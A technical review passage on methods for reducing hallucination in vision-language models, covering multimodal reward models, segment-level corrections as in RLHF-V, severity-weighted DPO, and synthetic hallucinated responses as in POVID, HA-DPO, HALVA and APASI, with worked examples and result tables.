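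Penalizing analysis backfired, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this was because the model kept writing after it had run out of accurate things to describe. InstructBLIP often ends its responses with a sentence of analysis, so making that sentence less likely also makes the response less likely to end there.

The evaluation did not measure coverage. Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise, so some of the improvement may come from safer wording.

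### What a reward model needs to detect a hallucination

Training on preference pairs does not ensure that a reward model uses the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three public sets of preference pairs. When they removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, because the models could guess the preferred response from the wording. These clues carried over poorly to other data. The ordinary reward models, which had the images, were right on 91.4% of pairs from their own dataset but on only 68.1% of pairs from the other two.

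The worst case was POVID, a dataset whose rejected responses are correct answers with errors inserted. A reward model trained on it was right on 100% of POVID's own test pairs but on only 47.8% in one transfer test, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognize inserted text. In RLHF-V's data, the preferred response is longer in 67.8% of pairs, but text-only reward models remained highly accurate on all three datasets after the lengths were balanced. A length penalty like the one in LLaVA-RLHF would therefore leave other shortcuts in place.

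One fix trains a text-only reward model alongside the full one and uses it to find the comparison pairs that need the image. Each pair's weight is the text-only model's loss divided by the sum of the two losses. If the text-only loss is 1.2 and the full model's is 0.3, the weight is 0.8. If the wording alone reveals the preferred response and the text-only loss is 0.1, the weight drops to 0.25, assuming the full model's loss is still 0.3. Accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the model's own dataset fell slightly, to 90.2%.

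Reweighting helped less when the reward models selected the best of 64 responses. On a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge receives the images, responses scored 3.26 without selection. Selection by a reward model trained on POVID raised the score to 3.43 with ordinary training and to 3.71 with reweighting. For reward models trained on the other two datasets, reweighting added only 0.04 and 0.06.

It also helps if the reward model judges one sentence at a time. In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that a single score for a long description is ambiguous, because most descriptions mix correct and incorrect sentences. They had annotators mark the errors in each sentence of 15,440 descriptions. Their reward model reads a description up to a given sentence and judges only that sentence. They combined it with an object detector that checks whether each noun matches something in the image.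 The detector needs no new labels and can catch objects that aren't in the image, but it does poorly on attributes and on relations between objects, so the team still wanted human judgments.

Written reasons make the biggest difference in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking responses and explaining their choices, producing 120,000 comparisons. The team trained a 7B reward model to write a critique before giving a score, and tested versions of it on 170 held-out pairs.

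| What the reward model learns from or receives | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Rankings only, no critique | 75% |
| Annotators' short explanations | 79% |
| Explanations that GPT-4o expanded | 85% |
| The same model, given a human critique when scoring | 93% |

The last step suggests that the main difficulty is finding the error, and that scoring it is easy once someone has pointed it out. Factual augmentation works on the same principle, since captions let the reward model check claims against text. The 93% is probably too optimistic, though, because the same annotators wrote the critiques and made the rankings the model has to predict, and a critique can reveal which response its writer preferred.

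The same reward model did much worse on hallucination outside its own data. It was right on 50.5% of the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o. Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO on the human comparisons, weighted by this reward model, raised its MMHal-Bench score from 3.22 to 4.08 but left its hallucination rate on that test at 38.54%. Object-level errors in its descriptions fell slightly, from 8.5% to 7.7%. LLaVA-RLHF's training on human preferences also improved answers overall without making hallucinated answers rarer on MMHal-Bench.

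### Human labels since 2025

Companies still train reward models on human comparisons, but mostly for general quality. In *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance's annotators rated several responses on a five-level scale and highlighted problems such as hallucinations. The developers balanced response lengths and gave annotators an initial ranking from an earlier reward model. They avoided inserting errors into correct answers, citing evidence that reward models learn the pattern of the edits, but they did generate caption pairs automatically to reduce hallucination. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained on preferences over text and images, aimed at helpfulness and following instructions. Apple's human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the comparisons, which limits how accurate any reward model trained on them can be.

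Length is still a problem for these general reward models. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) limits how much longer the preferred response can be than the rejected one in each training pair. Reinforcement learning with this reward model lengthened the chat model's average answer only from 274 to 283 tokens. Without the limit, the average rose to 361 tokens and scores on open-ended benchmarks went up. The paper keeps the limit anyway, judging that the higher scores would not mean a better experience for users.

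Research on hallucination specifically has largely moved to automatic labels. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) replaces human feedback with automatic metrics as the reward. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces a reward model that checks each claim against the image. Its training data is assembled automatically, with models' own perceptual mistakes as the negative examples. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) still uses M-HalDetect's human labels to evaluate a small reward model built on CLIP.

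*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that human preference labels are not necessary. Li, Fan and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL and trained only a linear layer of a few thousand parameters on its internal representations to score a caption higher than an edited copy. Most edits change a single fact, such as the color of a fence, so the two versions have nearly the same length and style. This at least partly avoids the weakness of POVID's longer insertions. The 32-billion-parameter reward model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 percentage points on VL-RewardBench.

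Another experiment used human-written captions as the preferred responses and the model's own captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The resulting reward model scored 36% on a general benchmark, worse than guessing, and consistently selected the more hallucinated captions. Human and machine captions differ in style and length as well as accuracy, and the reward model learned those differences too.

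They reduced hallucination most by training the reward model on the mistakes of the model they wanted to improve, Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL wrote several captions per image, automatic checks labeled them, and the team retrained the linear layer on those labels. Using the retrained reward model to select captions lowered the CHAIR hallucination rate by 5.1 percentage points compared with Qwen3-VL alone. The retraining also lowered the reward model's accuracy on every general reward benchmark, so a reward model's rank on those benchmarks is a poor guide to how much it will reduce hallucination.

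## Correcting a response segment by segment

Annotators comparing whole responses often have to choose between two flawed ones, and no reward model can repair this weakness because it arises before training starts. Suppose one caption of the bicycle photo counts the cars correctly but adds a dog that isn't there, while another leaves out the dog but wrongly reports two cars. Careful annotators could easily disagree about which is better. Even if they agree, the model never receives an example of a correct caption. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues blame the ambiguity of such choices for the poor quality of existing comparison data. They had annotators correct responses instead of ranking them, and trained the model directly on the corrections with a variant of DPO.

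### What a preference contains

Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum of three parts:

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ.

Yₚ is the true preference, such as greater accuracy. Yₛ is a shallow bias, a feature that correlates with preferred responses in the dataset but is unrelated to why people prefer them. Yₙ is noise from the many ways of wording the same thing.

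Suppose annotators prefer "In this photo, a cyclist passes one parked car" to the sentence with two cars and a dog. The corrected number of cars and the removal of the dog belong to Yₚ. The change from "a man rides a bicycle" to "a cyclist" belongs to Yₙ, since both are accurate. If preferred responses in the dataset often open with "In this photo", that phrase belongs to Yₛ, and a model could learn to use it without becoming any more accurate. The noise in Yₙ does not bias the model, but averaging it out takes more examples. Yu and colleagues use the equation only to sort differences and do not estimate the size of any term.

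Corrections keep the wording noise small because only the wrong segments change. Annotators corrected about 1,400 Muffin responses, rewriting two or three segments in each on average. Some of the prompts came from an existing tuning dataset, and GPT-4 wrote others that asked for detailed descriptions. The original response became y⁻ and the corrected one y⁺. For the bicycle caption, an annotator would change "two parked cars" to "one parked car" and delete "while a dog runs beside him". A correction also supplies the right wording, which the span labels in M-HalDetect did not.

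The text-only reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details* could pick out the preferred response in RLHF-V's pairs, so the corrections apparently leave a recognizable trace in the text. Yu and colleagues' claim that they exclude shallow bias is therefore too strong.

### Giving the corrected words more weight

Ordinary DPO gives every token in a response the same weight. Words before the first correction cancel out of the margin, but the unchanged words after it do not, because the model's probability for each word depends on everything before it. In a long description with an early correction, dozens of unchanged words add small differences to the margin that have little to do with accuracy.

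Dense DPO replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average:

score(y) = (1/N) · [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens) ],

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. If a response has 64 tokens and four of them are corrected, those four have 6% of the total weight in ordinary DPO. In dense DPO they count as 20 out of 80, or 25%.

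Dividing by N keeps longer responses from building up larger totals, but it also changes how quickly the loss falls. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each of the four corrected tokens in the preferred response by 2 and changes nothing else. Ordinary DPO sums these increases, giving a margin of 8. With β = 0.5, the value used for RLHF-V, its loss drops from 0.693 to 0.018, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. The dense score rises by only 40/80, or 0.5, which leaves the loss at 0.576, so dense DPO keeps training on the pair. Any difference in results between the two methods could therefore come from this slower fall in loss as well as from the extra weight on corrected words.

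### What the corrections achieved

Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. Yu and colleagues also made two changes unrelated to preferences. They tuned the model on VQAv2, a public set of short questions about photos with human-written answers. They stopped randomly cropping training images, a common way to add variety, because a crop can remove an object that the text still mentions, which can teach the model to describe things it cannot see.

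The results below come from MHumanEval's 146 samples. Each figure is the share of responses with at least one error of that kind.

| Version of the model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, unchanged | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
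| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% |
| RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate reported in the paper's abstract covers only object hallucinations. The share of responses containing one fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share containing any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a 26% reduction.

Half of that 19-point drop came from tuning on VQAv2, before the model trained on any corrections. This tuning accounts for most of the reduction in counting errors, perhaps because many short questions about photos ask how many of something there are. Object errors fell only after the model trained on the corrections.

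The evidence for the dense weighting is weak. Dense weighting beat ordinary DPO by two percentage points, or three of 146 responses. Ordinary DPO did better on numbers and worse on positions, and the two tied on objects. Removing random cropping made a difference of six responses, but the version with cropping had fewer object errors, when the argument against cropping implies it should have more. The standard error at these rates is about four points, so neither comparison is conclusive.

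On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a wrong object fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%. The model's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 on conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 on detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 on complex reasoning. Yu and colleagues call these scores comparable to the base model's. They also found that GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V, which makes GPT-4V's similar rate of object errors more impressive.

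### Errors that come from the scene

Models often hallucinate objects that usually appear in a setting, such as a person in a street. Yu and colleagues tested whether corrections reduce this tendency. For each of four scenes (living room, kitchen, bathroom and street), they took the ten most common objects and compared how often a model hallucinated them in that scene with how often it did so across all images. The rate was higher within the scene by 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 points for GPT-4V and 1.7 points for RLHF-V, which was trained on corrections. They conclude that corrections teach the model where reasonable generalization ends.

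Averaged over the four scenes, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, and RLHF-V's rose from 3.9% to 5.6%. RLHF-V's increase is smaller in percentage points because its rate was low to begin with, but the scene raised both rates by a little over 40%.

A second experiment supports correcting the model's own responses instead of giving it better ones to imitate. When Yu and colleagues tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of responses with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the original Muffin. Like the Qwen3-VL captions that Chen and colleagues used, these descriptions probably contained more detail than the model could make out. A corrected response contains no more detail than the model already tried to give, apart from the annotator's changes.

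### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on 2,200 of the human rankings collected for LLaVA-RLHF. The model reached about the same hallucination rate on MHumanEval with only 200 corrections, and the rate kept falling as they added more.

This is the most striking result in the paper, but it does not isolate the effect of correcting segments. The corrections fix Muffin's own mistakes, whereas the responses in Sun and colleagues' comparisons came from their tuned LLaVA model. Some of the gain may therefore come from training Muffin on its own errors rather than from marking the exact words. The benefit did shrink when the corrections were used to train a different model. They lowered the original LLaVA's hallucination rate by only about 6% in relative terms, and Yu and colleagues later reported in *RLAIF-V*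 that LLaVA-1.5 trained on the corrections still named a wrong object in 28.5% of its descriptions.

The comparison also leaves out how much work each label takes. An annotator who corrects a 64-word response has to check every claim and write replacements in two or three places, while one who ranks two responses only has to choose between them. The gap between 200 corrections and 2,200 rankings would be smaller if measured in hours, though the corrections could still take less time overall.

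### Models as correctors

Having models make the corrections can save that work. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a detector to find the errors and a rewriter to remove them.

They began with labels from OpenAI's models. An early version of the paper describes labeling 5,000 image descriptions and 1,000 answers to reasoning questions. The images came from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people annotated objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For the descriptions, GPT-4 read those annotations as text, which Xiao and colleagues considered more accurate than looking at the image. For the questions, GPT-4V looked at the image. For each sentence, the model gave the type of any hallucination, a reason, and a severity score of 1 for a minor detail, 2 for a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable,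 or 3 for an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene. In the bicycle caption, the invented dog might score 3 and the extra car 1 or 2.

Xiao and colleagues used these labels to train an open vision-language model as the detector. On a public test of hallucination detection, it averaged an F1 of 85.5 on individual claims, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4V using external tools. LLaVA then rewrote each new response to remove the errors the detector found, and the original and the rewrite formed a preference pair. They estimated that 16,000 pairs cost $600 this way, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with human annotators. The human figure is 30 cents a pair, the same as Sun and colleagues paid for a choice between two responses, so it probably understates the cost of careful corrections.

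The detector matters most in this pipeline. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, with wrong objects counted per response.

| Training data and method | Object HalBench, responses with a wrong object | AMBER, responses with a wrong object | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewrites without the detector | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
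| Detector and rewriter, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detector and rewriter, severity-weighted DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

When LLaVA rewrote responses without being told what was wrong with them, training on the rewrites barely helped. When the same model was given the detector's findings, training on its rewrites cut object errors on Object HalBench to a small fraction of the original rate. Finding an error is evidently much harder for these models than fixing it. The most accurate versions also had the lowest object coverage, about six points below the version trained on coarse feedback. Their responses were also 19% shorter on average in one sample.

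The abstract gives reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the paper's results imply 89% and 63%. The figures in the first row exactly match those in earlier papers and were probably reprinted from them. Comparisons among the other four rows are safer because Xiao and colleagues trained all of those versions themselves.

The method also cut Qwen-VL-Chat's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 36.0% to 11.0%, using 6,000 pairs made from the model's own responses. Silkie, which started from the same model and trained on 80,000 pairs of whole responses judged by GPT-4V, reached 25.3%. This comparison has the same flaw as the one between corrections and rankings, because Silkie's pairs came from 12 models.

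### Weighting by severity

Xiao and colleagues call their training method hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO). It averages the severity scores over all sentences of the rejected response, counting accurate sentences as 0, and uses the average S as a weight:

L = −log σ( β · [ log(p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)) − S · log(p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

HSA-DPO aims to penalize serious hallucinations more than minor ones. A five-sentence description with one invented dog gets S = 3/5 = 0.6, while one with a single minor error gets 0.2. Ordinary DPO corresponds to S = 1, which a response would reach with, for example, a minor error in every sentence. GPT-4V rated LLaVA-1.5's responses at about 0.8 on average before training, so for a typical pair HSA-DPO probably pushes the rejected response down less than ordinary DPO does.

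The weight also disturbs the cancellation that DPO relies on. The words that both responses share at the start count once in the preferred response and S times in the rejected one, so training makes them slightly more probable when S is below 1 and less probable when S is above 1. If the bicycle caption were a one-sentence response with a severity of 3, the loss would lower the probability of "A man rides a bicycle past", which is correct. As in fine-grained DPO, the term β log Z(x) also no longer cancels.

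The weighting lowered Object HalBench errors from 6.7% to 5.3%, a difference of about four responses out of 300. The improvement might come from treating severe errors differently or from the gentler penalty on most rejected responses. A run with the same reduced weight on every pair would help distinguish these explanations, but the published ablations do not include one.

In a later study, *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar small gain. They had GPT-4V make minimal corrections to 5,000 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, and a manual check put GPT-4V's accuracy at 93.5%. Their severity score depends partly on whether LLaVA-1.5 can recognize its own mistake. A sentence scores 0.5 if the model agrees that it is wrong when asked, 1 if the model agrees only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if the model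 still disagrees. The score is higher if the sentence contains several types of error or invented objects.

With the same form of loss as HSA-DPO, this weighting reduced hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench from 49% to 44%, or about five answers out of 96. The share of captions with a wrong object fell from 5.6% to 4.5%. Two groups have now found gains from this kind of weighting, but both gains are small next to those from ordinary DPO on the same corrected data. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO had already reduced the share of captions with a wrong object from 47.3% to 5.6%.

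Other work from 2026 changes the preference pairs and keeps the loss mostly the same. *HII-DPO* (2026) keeps only pairs that are identical up to one sentence, where the preferred sentence is accurate and the rejected one names something absent. The rationale is that a full-length rejected response still contains many correct statements, which training would push down along with the error. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* pairs the model's own hallucinated response with a corrected and enriched version and trains with ordinary DPO. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) checks pairs that already have severity scores before reusing them. Two small commercial models judge whether the preferred response removes the error and keeps the important content, and a pair passes if either model approves.

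### Separate rewards for each type of error

Segment-level feedback also works with reinforcement learning. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) argues that a single reward for the whole response is especially limiting when only a small part of the response is hallucinated. In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) gave the model a reward after each part of a sentence, with a separate score for each of three types of error.

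ChatGPT breaks each part of a response into simple facts about objects, attributes and relations. For "while a dog runs beside him", the facts are that there is a dog and that it runs beside the man. LLaVA-1.5 then checks each fact against the image. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates too, but Jing and Du argue that it is more reliable when it only has to judge one short statement. If any fact of a given type is wrong, the whole part gets an error label for that type. Jing and Du used labels on 3,500 COCO images to train three 13B reward models, one per type. They then used PPO to train a 7B LLaVA model on 14,000 more images, adding the three scores together at the last token of each part, so any penalty for the dog comes right after the clause that mentions it.

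| Version of the 7B model | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Captions with a wrong object (CHAIR) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 67% | 7.0% |
| One reward model for the whole response | 60% | 7.0% |
| Three reward models (FGAIF) | 36% | 6.2% |
| Without the object reward | 56% | 6.8% |
| Without the attribute reward | 45% | 6.3% |
| Without the relation reward | 44% | 6.4% |

The improvement on MMHal-Bench is large, from 64 hallucinated answers out of 96 to 35, but on CHAIR it is only eight captions out of 1,000. The MMHal-Bench scores look less reliable when compared with those of other models Jing and Du tested. MiniGPT-4, an early open model, had a hallucination rate of 24% on the same test, better than FGAIF, although it was far worse at POPE's yes-or-no questions and put wrong objects in 17.4% of its captions. Answer length may explain much of FGAIF's gain over the original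 LLaVA, whose answers were more than three times as long, but not its small CHAIR gain over LLaVA-RLHF, since those two models' answers averaged about 60 and 59 in length.

Unlike FGAIF, the version with one reward model scores the response as a whole and does not separate the types of error. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the gain came from knowing the type of an error or from knowing where it was.

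Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the type of error corrected may matter less. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 corrections of one type at a time. Corrections to invented objects reduced the share of captions with a wrong object from 47.3% to 36.7%. Corrections to attributes, such as color and size, reduced it to 37.7%, and corrections to numbers reduced it to 40.7%. A model that learns to get colors right apparently also invents fewer objects. It may be relying more on the image or making fewer claims, and the study reports no coverage scores that would distinguish the two.

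## Writing hallucinated responses to train against

Correcting a response requires finding its errors, which open vision-language models do poorly. Adding errors is much easier. If developers already have an accurate caption of the bicycle photo, adding any false detail makes it worse, so nobody has to judge which version is better. Several methods build preference pairs this way. However, the added errors can leave traces in the wording, and a model can learn to avoid those traces without using the image. The errors may also be ones that the model would never have made.

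### Inserting errors into a correct answer

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced POVID, a method that used 17,000 examples from LLaVA's tuning data and kept the original answers as the preferred responses. GPT-4V wrote the rejected ones. In captions, it added objects that often appear alongside those in the image, and changed relations and attributes. For the bicycle photo, "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car" might become "A man pushes a red bicycle past one parked car while a dog runs beside him". In reasoning problems, it added errors to the reasoning and changed the final answer only if the new reasoning required it.

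The preferred answers are not always accurate, because LLaVA's tuning data contains mistakes. A mistake that GPT-4V left unchanged appears in both responses and largely cancels out of the DPO margin, so training does little to reinforce it and nothing to remove it.

### Answering from a noisy image

POVID gets a second rejected response from the model in training. Zhou and colleagues blend the image with random noise:

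noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a starts near 1 and shrinks as they add more noise. With a moderately noisy picture, which a person could still recognize, the model relies more on words that usually go together. In their example, the image shows a knife and a plate, and the text so far mentions the knife. Under moderate noise, the model gives "fork" a higher probability than "plate". Under heavy noise the most likely word is "pixel", because the model starts to describe the noise, so the amount has to be chosen with care.

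At each position in the rejected response, the procedure takes the token that the model finds most probable given the noisy image and the preceding words of the preferred response, rather than its own earlier predictions. Suppose the preferred response is "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car". After "past", the noise might lead the model to predict "two" instead of "one". The next prediction still follows "past one", so it is likely to be "parked", and the one after that "car". The rejected response is then "A man rides a bicycle past two parked car", which is ungrammatical but differs from the preferred response only where the noise changed the model's prediction. The procedure makes these responses during training, so they reflect the current model's mistakes.

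Writing R(y|x) for the log ratio log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)], the full loss is

L = −log σ( α · R(y⁺|x) − β₁ · R(yᵗ|x) − β₂ · R(yⁿ|xⁿ) ),

where yᵗ is GPT-4V's version, yⁿ is the response to the noisy input xⁿ, and α, β₁ and β₂ set the weights. Because the last term has a different input, the β log Z(x) terms in the DPO derivation no longer cancel.

Zhou and colleagues tested each source of rejected responses on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

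| Rejected responses | Captions with a wrong object (CHAIR) | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8% | 2.42 |
| GPT-4V's insertions only | 39.6% | 2.65 |
| Noisy images only | 50.4% | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8% | 2.69 |

GPT-4V's insertions helped more than the model's own responses to noisy images. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since the full procedure makes three passes through the data with the insertions alone and only one with the noisy images.

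The POVID team also trained the same model with DPO on other groups' data. The share of captions with a wrong object was 44.6% with the RLHF-V corrections, 54.0% with the human comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF, and 56.3% with the GPT-4V rankings used for Silkie. Training only on the errors GPT-4V inserted gave a lower share than all three, although POVID has about 12 times as many pairs as RLHF-V.

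### When the wording gives the answer away

A preference pair teaches accuracy only if accuracy is the main difference between the two responses. If the rejected responses are also longer, use a different style or favor certain words, the model can lower the loss by learning those differences instead. The reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details* apparently did this with POVID's data.

Learning a shortcut makes a reward model fail elsewhere, but it may still improve a vision-language model's CHAIR score. Suppose many of GPT-4V's insertions are extra clauses about a nearby object, such as "while a dog runs beside him". DPO could make all such clauses less probable, whether or not the dog is there. The model would invent fewer objects but also leave out more real ones. POVID's fall from 66.8% to 31.8% could therefore come from better use of the image or from this shortcut, and Zhou and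 colleagues did not report coverage.

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents HA-DPO, a method designed to keep style out of the comparison. The model in training first describes images from Visual Genome. GPT-4 then checks each description against the human annotations of the image and corrects the wrong sentences. At this point the rejected response is in the model's style, while the preferred one is partly in GPT-4's. For the bicycle photo, the pair might be "The image shows a man riding a bicycle past two parked cars" and "A cyclist makes his way past a lone parked vehicle". Almost every word differs, so the correction to the number of cars accounts for only a small part of the training update.

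GPT-4 therefore rewrites both responses, three times each, with instructions not to change any detail. Both responses end up in GPT-4's style, and the rejected one keeps its original mistakes. The final dataset has 2,000 images, 6,000 accurate descriptions, 6,000 hallucinated descriptions, and about 10,000 pairs in question-and-answer form.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the rewriting by training MiniGPT-4 with and without it. They measured fluency as the percentage of a description's words, or of its four-word sequences, that are distinct. A model that repeats itself scores low. For example, "a car a car a car" contains two distinct words out of six, or 33%.

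| Training | β | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| Styles differ | 0.1 | 17.9% | 25.9% |
| Same style | 0.1 | 56.8% | 90.0% |
| Styles differ | 1.0 | 57.2% | 91.8% |
| Same style | 1.0 | 60.1% | 95.4% |

At β = 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues used for their main results, training on mismatched styles made the model repeat the same words and sentences. Raising β to 1, which holds the model closer to its reference model, prevented most of the damage. The experiment shows that a style mismatch can ruin a model's writing, but not that matching the styles makes the model more accurate, because they did not compare hallucination rates with and without the rewriting.

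Rewriting may also leave other differences between the preferred and rejected responses, such as length. In the worked example, a photo of skiers, the first rewritten version of the rejected response has 83 words, while the first rewritten version of the preferred response has 38. GPT-4 had replaced claims about trees and clouds with repetitive facts from the annotations, which the rewriting then condensed. If many pairs resemble this example, the model also learns to write less. GPT-4 marked the trees and clouds as hallucinations only because no annotation mentioned them, so they may still have been in the photo. In a check on 20 images, GPT-4 judged 88.3% of sentences correctly from the annotations alone and 95.8% when people added further facts about each image.

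HA-DPO's gains were largest on yes-or-no questions. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 51.1% to 86.1%, mainly because it stopped answering "yes" to almost every question (98.7% of the time before training, 42.2% after). Its descriptions improved much less. On 200 images, the share of sentences that GPT-4 judged to contain a hallucination fell from 47.3% to 44.4%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that share fell from 36.7% to 34.0%, and accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 79.8% to 81.5%. LLaVA's total score on MME, a test of general abilities, fell slightly, from 1,866 to 1,817.

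### Swapping a phrase for a likely mistake

Changing only a few phrases in a correct response removes most differences in style and length between it and the hallucinated one. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, started with accurate descriptions of Visual Genome images, written by Gemini Vision Pro from the images and their annotations. They then replaced objects, attributes, actions and locations with wrong ones. Some replacements came from lists of things that often appear together in a large dataset, and others from a language model. In their example, a young man skateboarding in a skate park becomes a young woman rollerblading in a roller rink. The bicycle caption might become "A man rides a scooter past one parked truck". For yes-or-no questions, taken from HA-DPO's data, they reversed the answer.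 The training set has 21,500 examples, and they call the trained models HALVA.

The loss compares only the phrases that changed. If P⁺ is the probability of a correct phrase, given the image, the prompt and the preceding words, and P⁻ is the probability of its replacement in the other response, then the loss for that phrase is

L = −log[ P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻) ],

averaged over all the replaced phrases. This equals −log σ(log P⁺ − log P⁻), so it has the same form as DPO with β = 1 and no reference model.

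The HALVA loss has no reference model, so it weights pairs differently from DPO. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same loss, however unlikely the rejected response is. In the HALVA loss, the strength of the update is proportional to P⁻/(P⁺ + P⁻). If the model gives "car" a probability of 0.40 and "truck" 0.10, this fraction is 0.2. If the replacement were "submarine", with a probability of 0.0001, the fraction would be about 0.00025, and the pair would have almost no effect. The loss therefore gives little weight to invented errors that the model would almost never make, which partly answers the second objection to invented errors. It does not add the likely errors that are missing from the replacement lists.

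Without a reference model, nothing in this loss stops the model from drifting, so Sarkar and colleagues add a separate penalty. On a stored response, each token t adds

p₀(t) · log[ p₀(t) / p(t) ],

where p₀(t) and p(t) are its probabilities under the frozen model and the model in training. If a token's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.45, the penalty is 0.62. If it drops from 0.10 to 0.05, the penalty is only 0.07. The model therefore pays most for abandoning words that it used to consider nearly certain. Reinforcement learning's usual penalty averages over new responses from the model in training, whereas this one needs only stored text.

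HALVA's training took 342 steps and changed only the language model. On CHAIR, the share of descriptions from the 7B model that contained a wrong object fell from 50.0% to 41.4%, and the average length fell from 100.6 to 92.2. HA-DPO did slightly better, at 38.2% with an average length of 91.0. Sarkar and colleagues base their case for HALVA on detail and general ability. On AMBER, HALVA named more of the real objects than HA-DPO while hallucinating less, and it stayed closer to the original model. They argue that a loss over the whole response gives a noisy signal that pushes the model away from its starting point and weakens its general skills.

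### Adding errors to the model's own answer

POVID, HA-DPO and HALVA all depend on a commercial model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that dependence with a method called APASI, in which the model being trained writes both responses. The preferred response is the model's ordinary description of an image, which may already contain mistakes, and the rejected response is the same description with more mistakes added.

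The procedure first counts how often the model mentions objects together across all its descriptions. By default, it then replaces 20% of the sentences in each description, or about one sentence in a typical description of five or six. It never replaces the first sentence, and it favors later ones because hallucinations concentrate there. For each chosen sentence, it looks up an absent object that often appears with the objects in the rest of the description. For the bicycle photo, this might be a traffic light. The procedure inserts the object into a fixed opening, such as "In the background, a traffic light can be seen", and the model completes the sentence without access to the image, producing a fluent statement based entirely on word associations.

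Lu and colleagues checked these assumptions on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Of the objects the model hallucinated, 67.9% were among the five that most often appear with an object it had named correctly, and 25.9% were the one that appears most often. Deleting the fifth sentence of each description cut the share of descriptions that contained a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 37.0%, whereas deleting the first sentence cut it only to 49.8%.

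They then varied how the errors were made, keeping the rest of the training the same.

| How the rejected response differs | Captions with a wrong object (CHAIR) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% |
| New sentence about a co-occurring absent object | 38.1% |
| New sentence about a random absent object | 44.4% |
| Single words swapped for co-occurring objects | 49.6% |
| New sentence with no absent object specified | 66.7% |

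The method in the last row does worse than no training. When a model guesses without the image and isn't given an absent object to write about, it often writes something true. In the published example, a photo of a man holding a kite, the "rejected" sentence describes the kite, so training teaches the model to avoid a correct statement.

The word swaps barely helped, apparently because they produced absurd phrases such as a man "holding a car with long streamers". HALVA also swaps phrases and did reduce hallucination, so swapping can work. HALVA's replacements fit their sentences better, and its loss gives little weight to those that don't fit.

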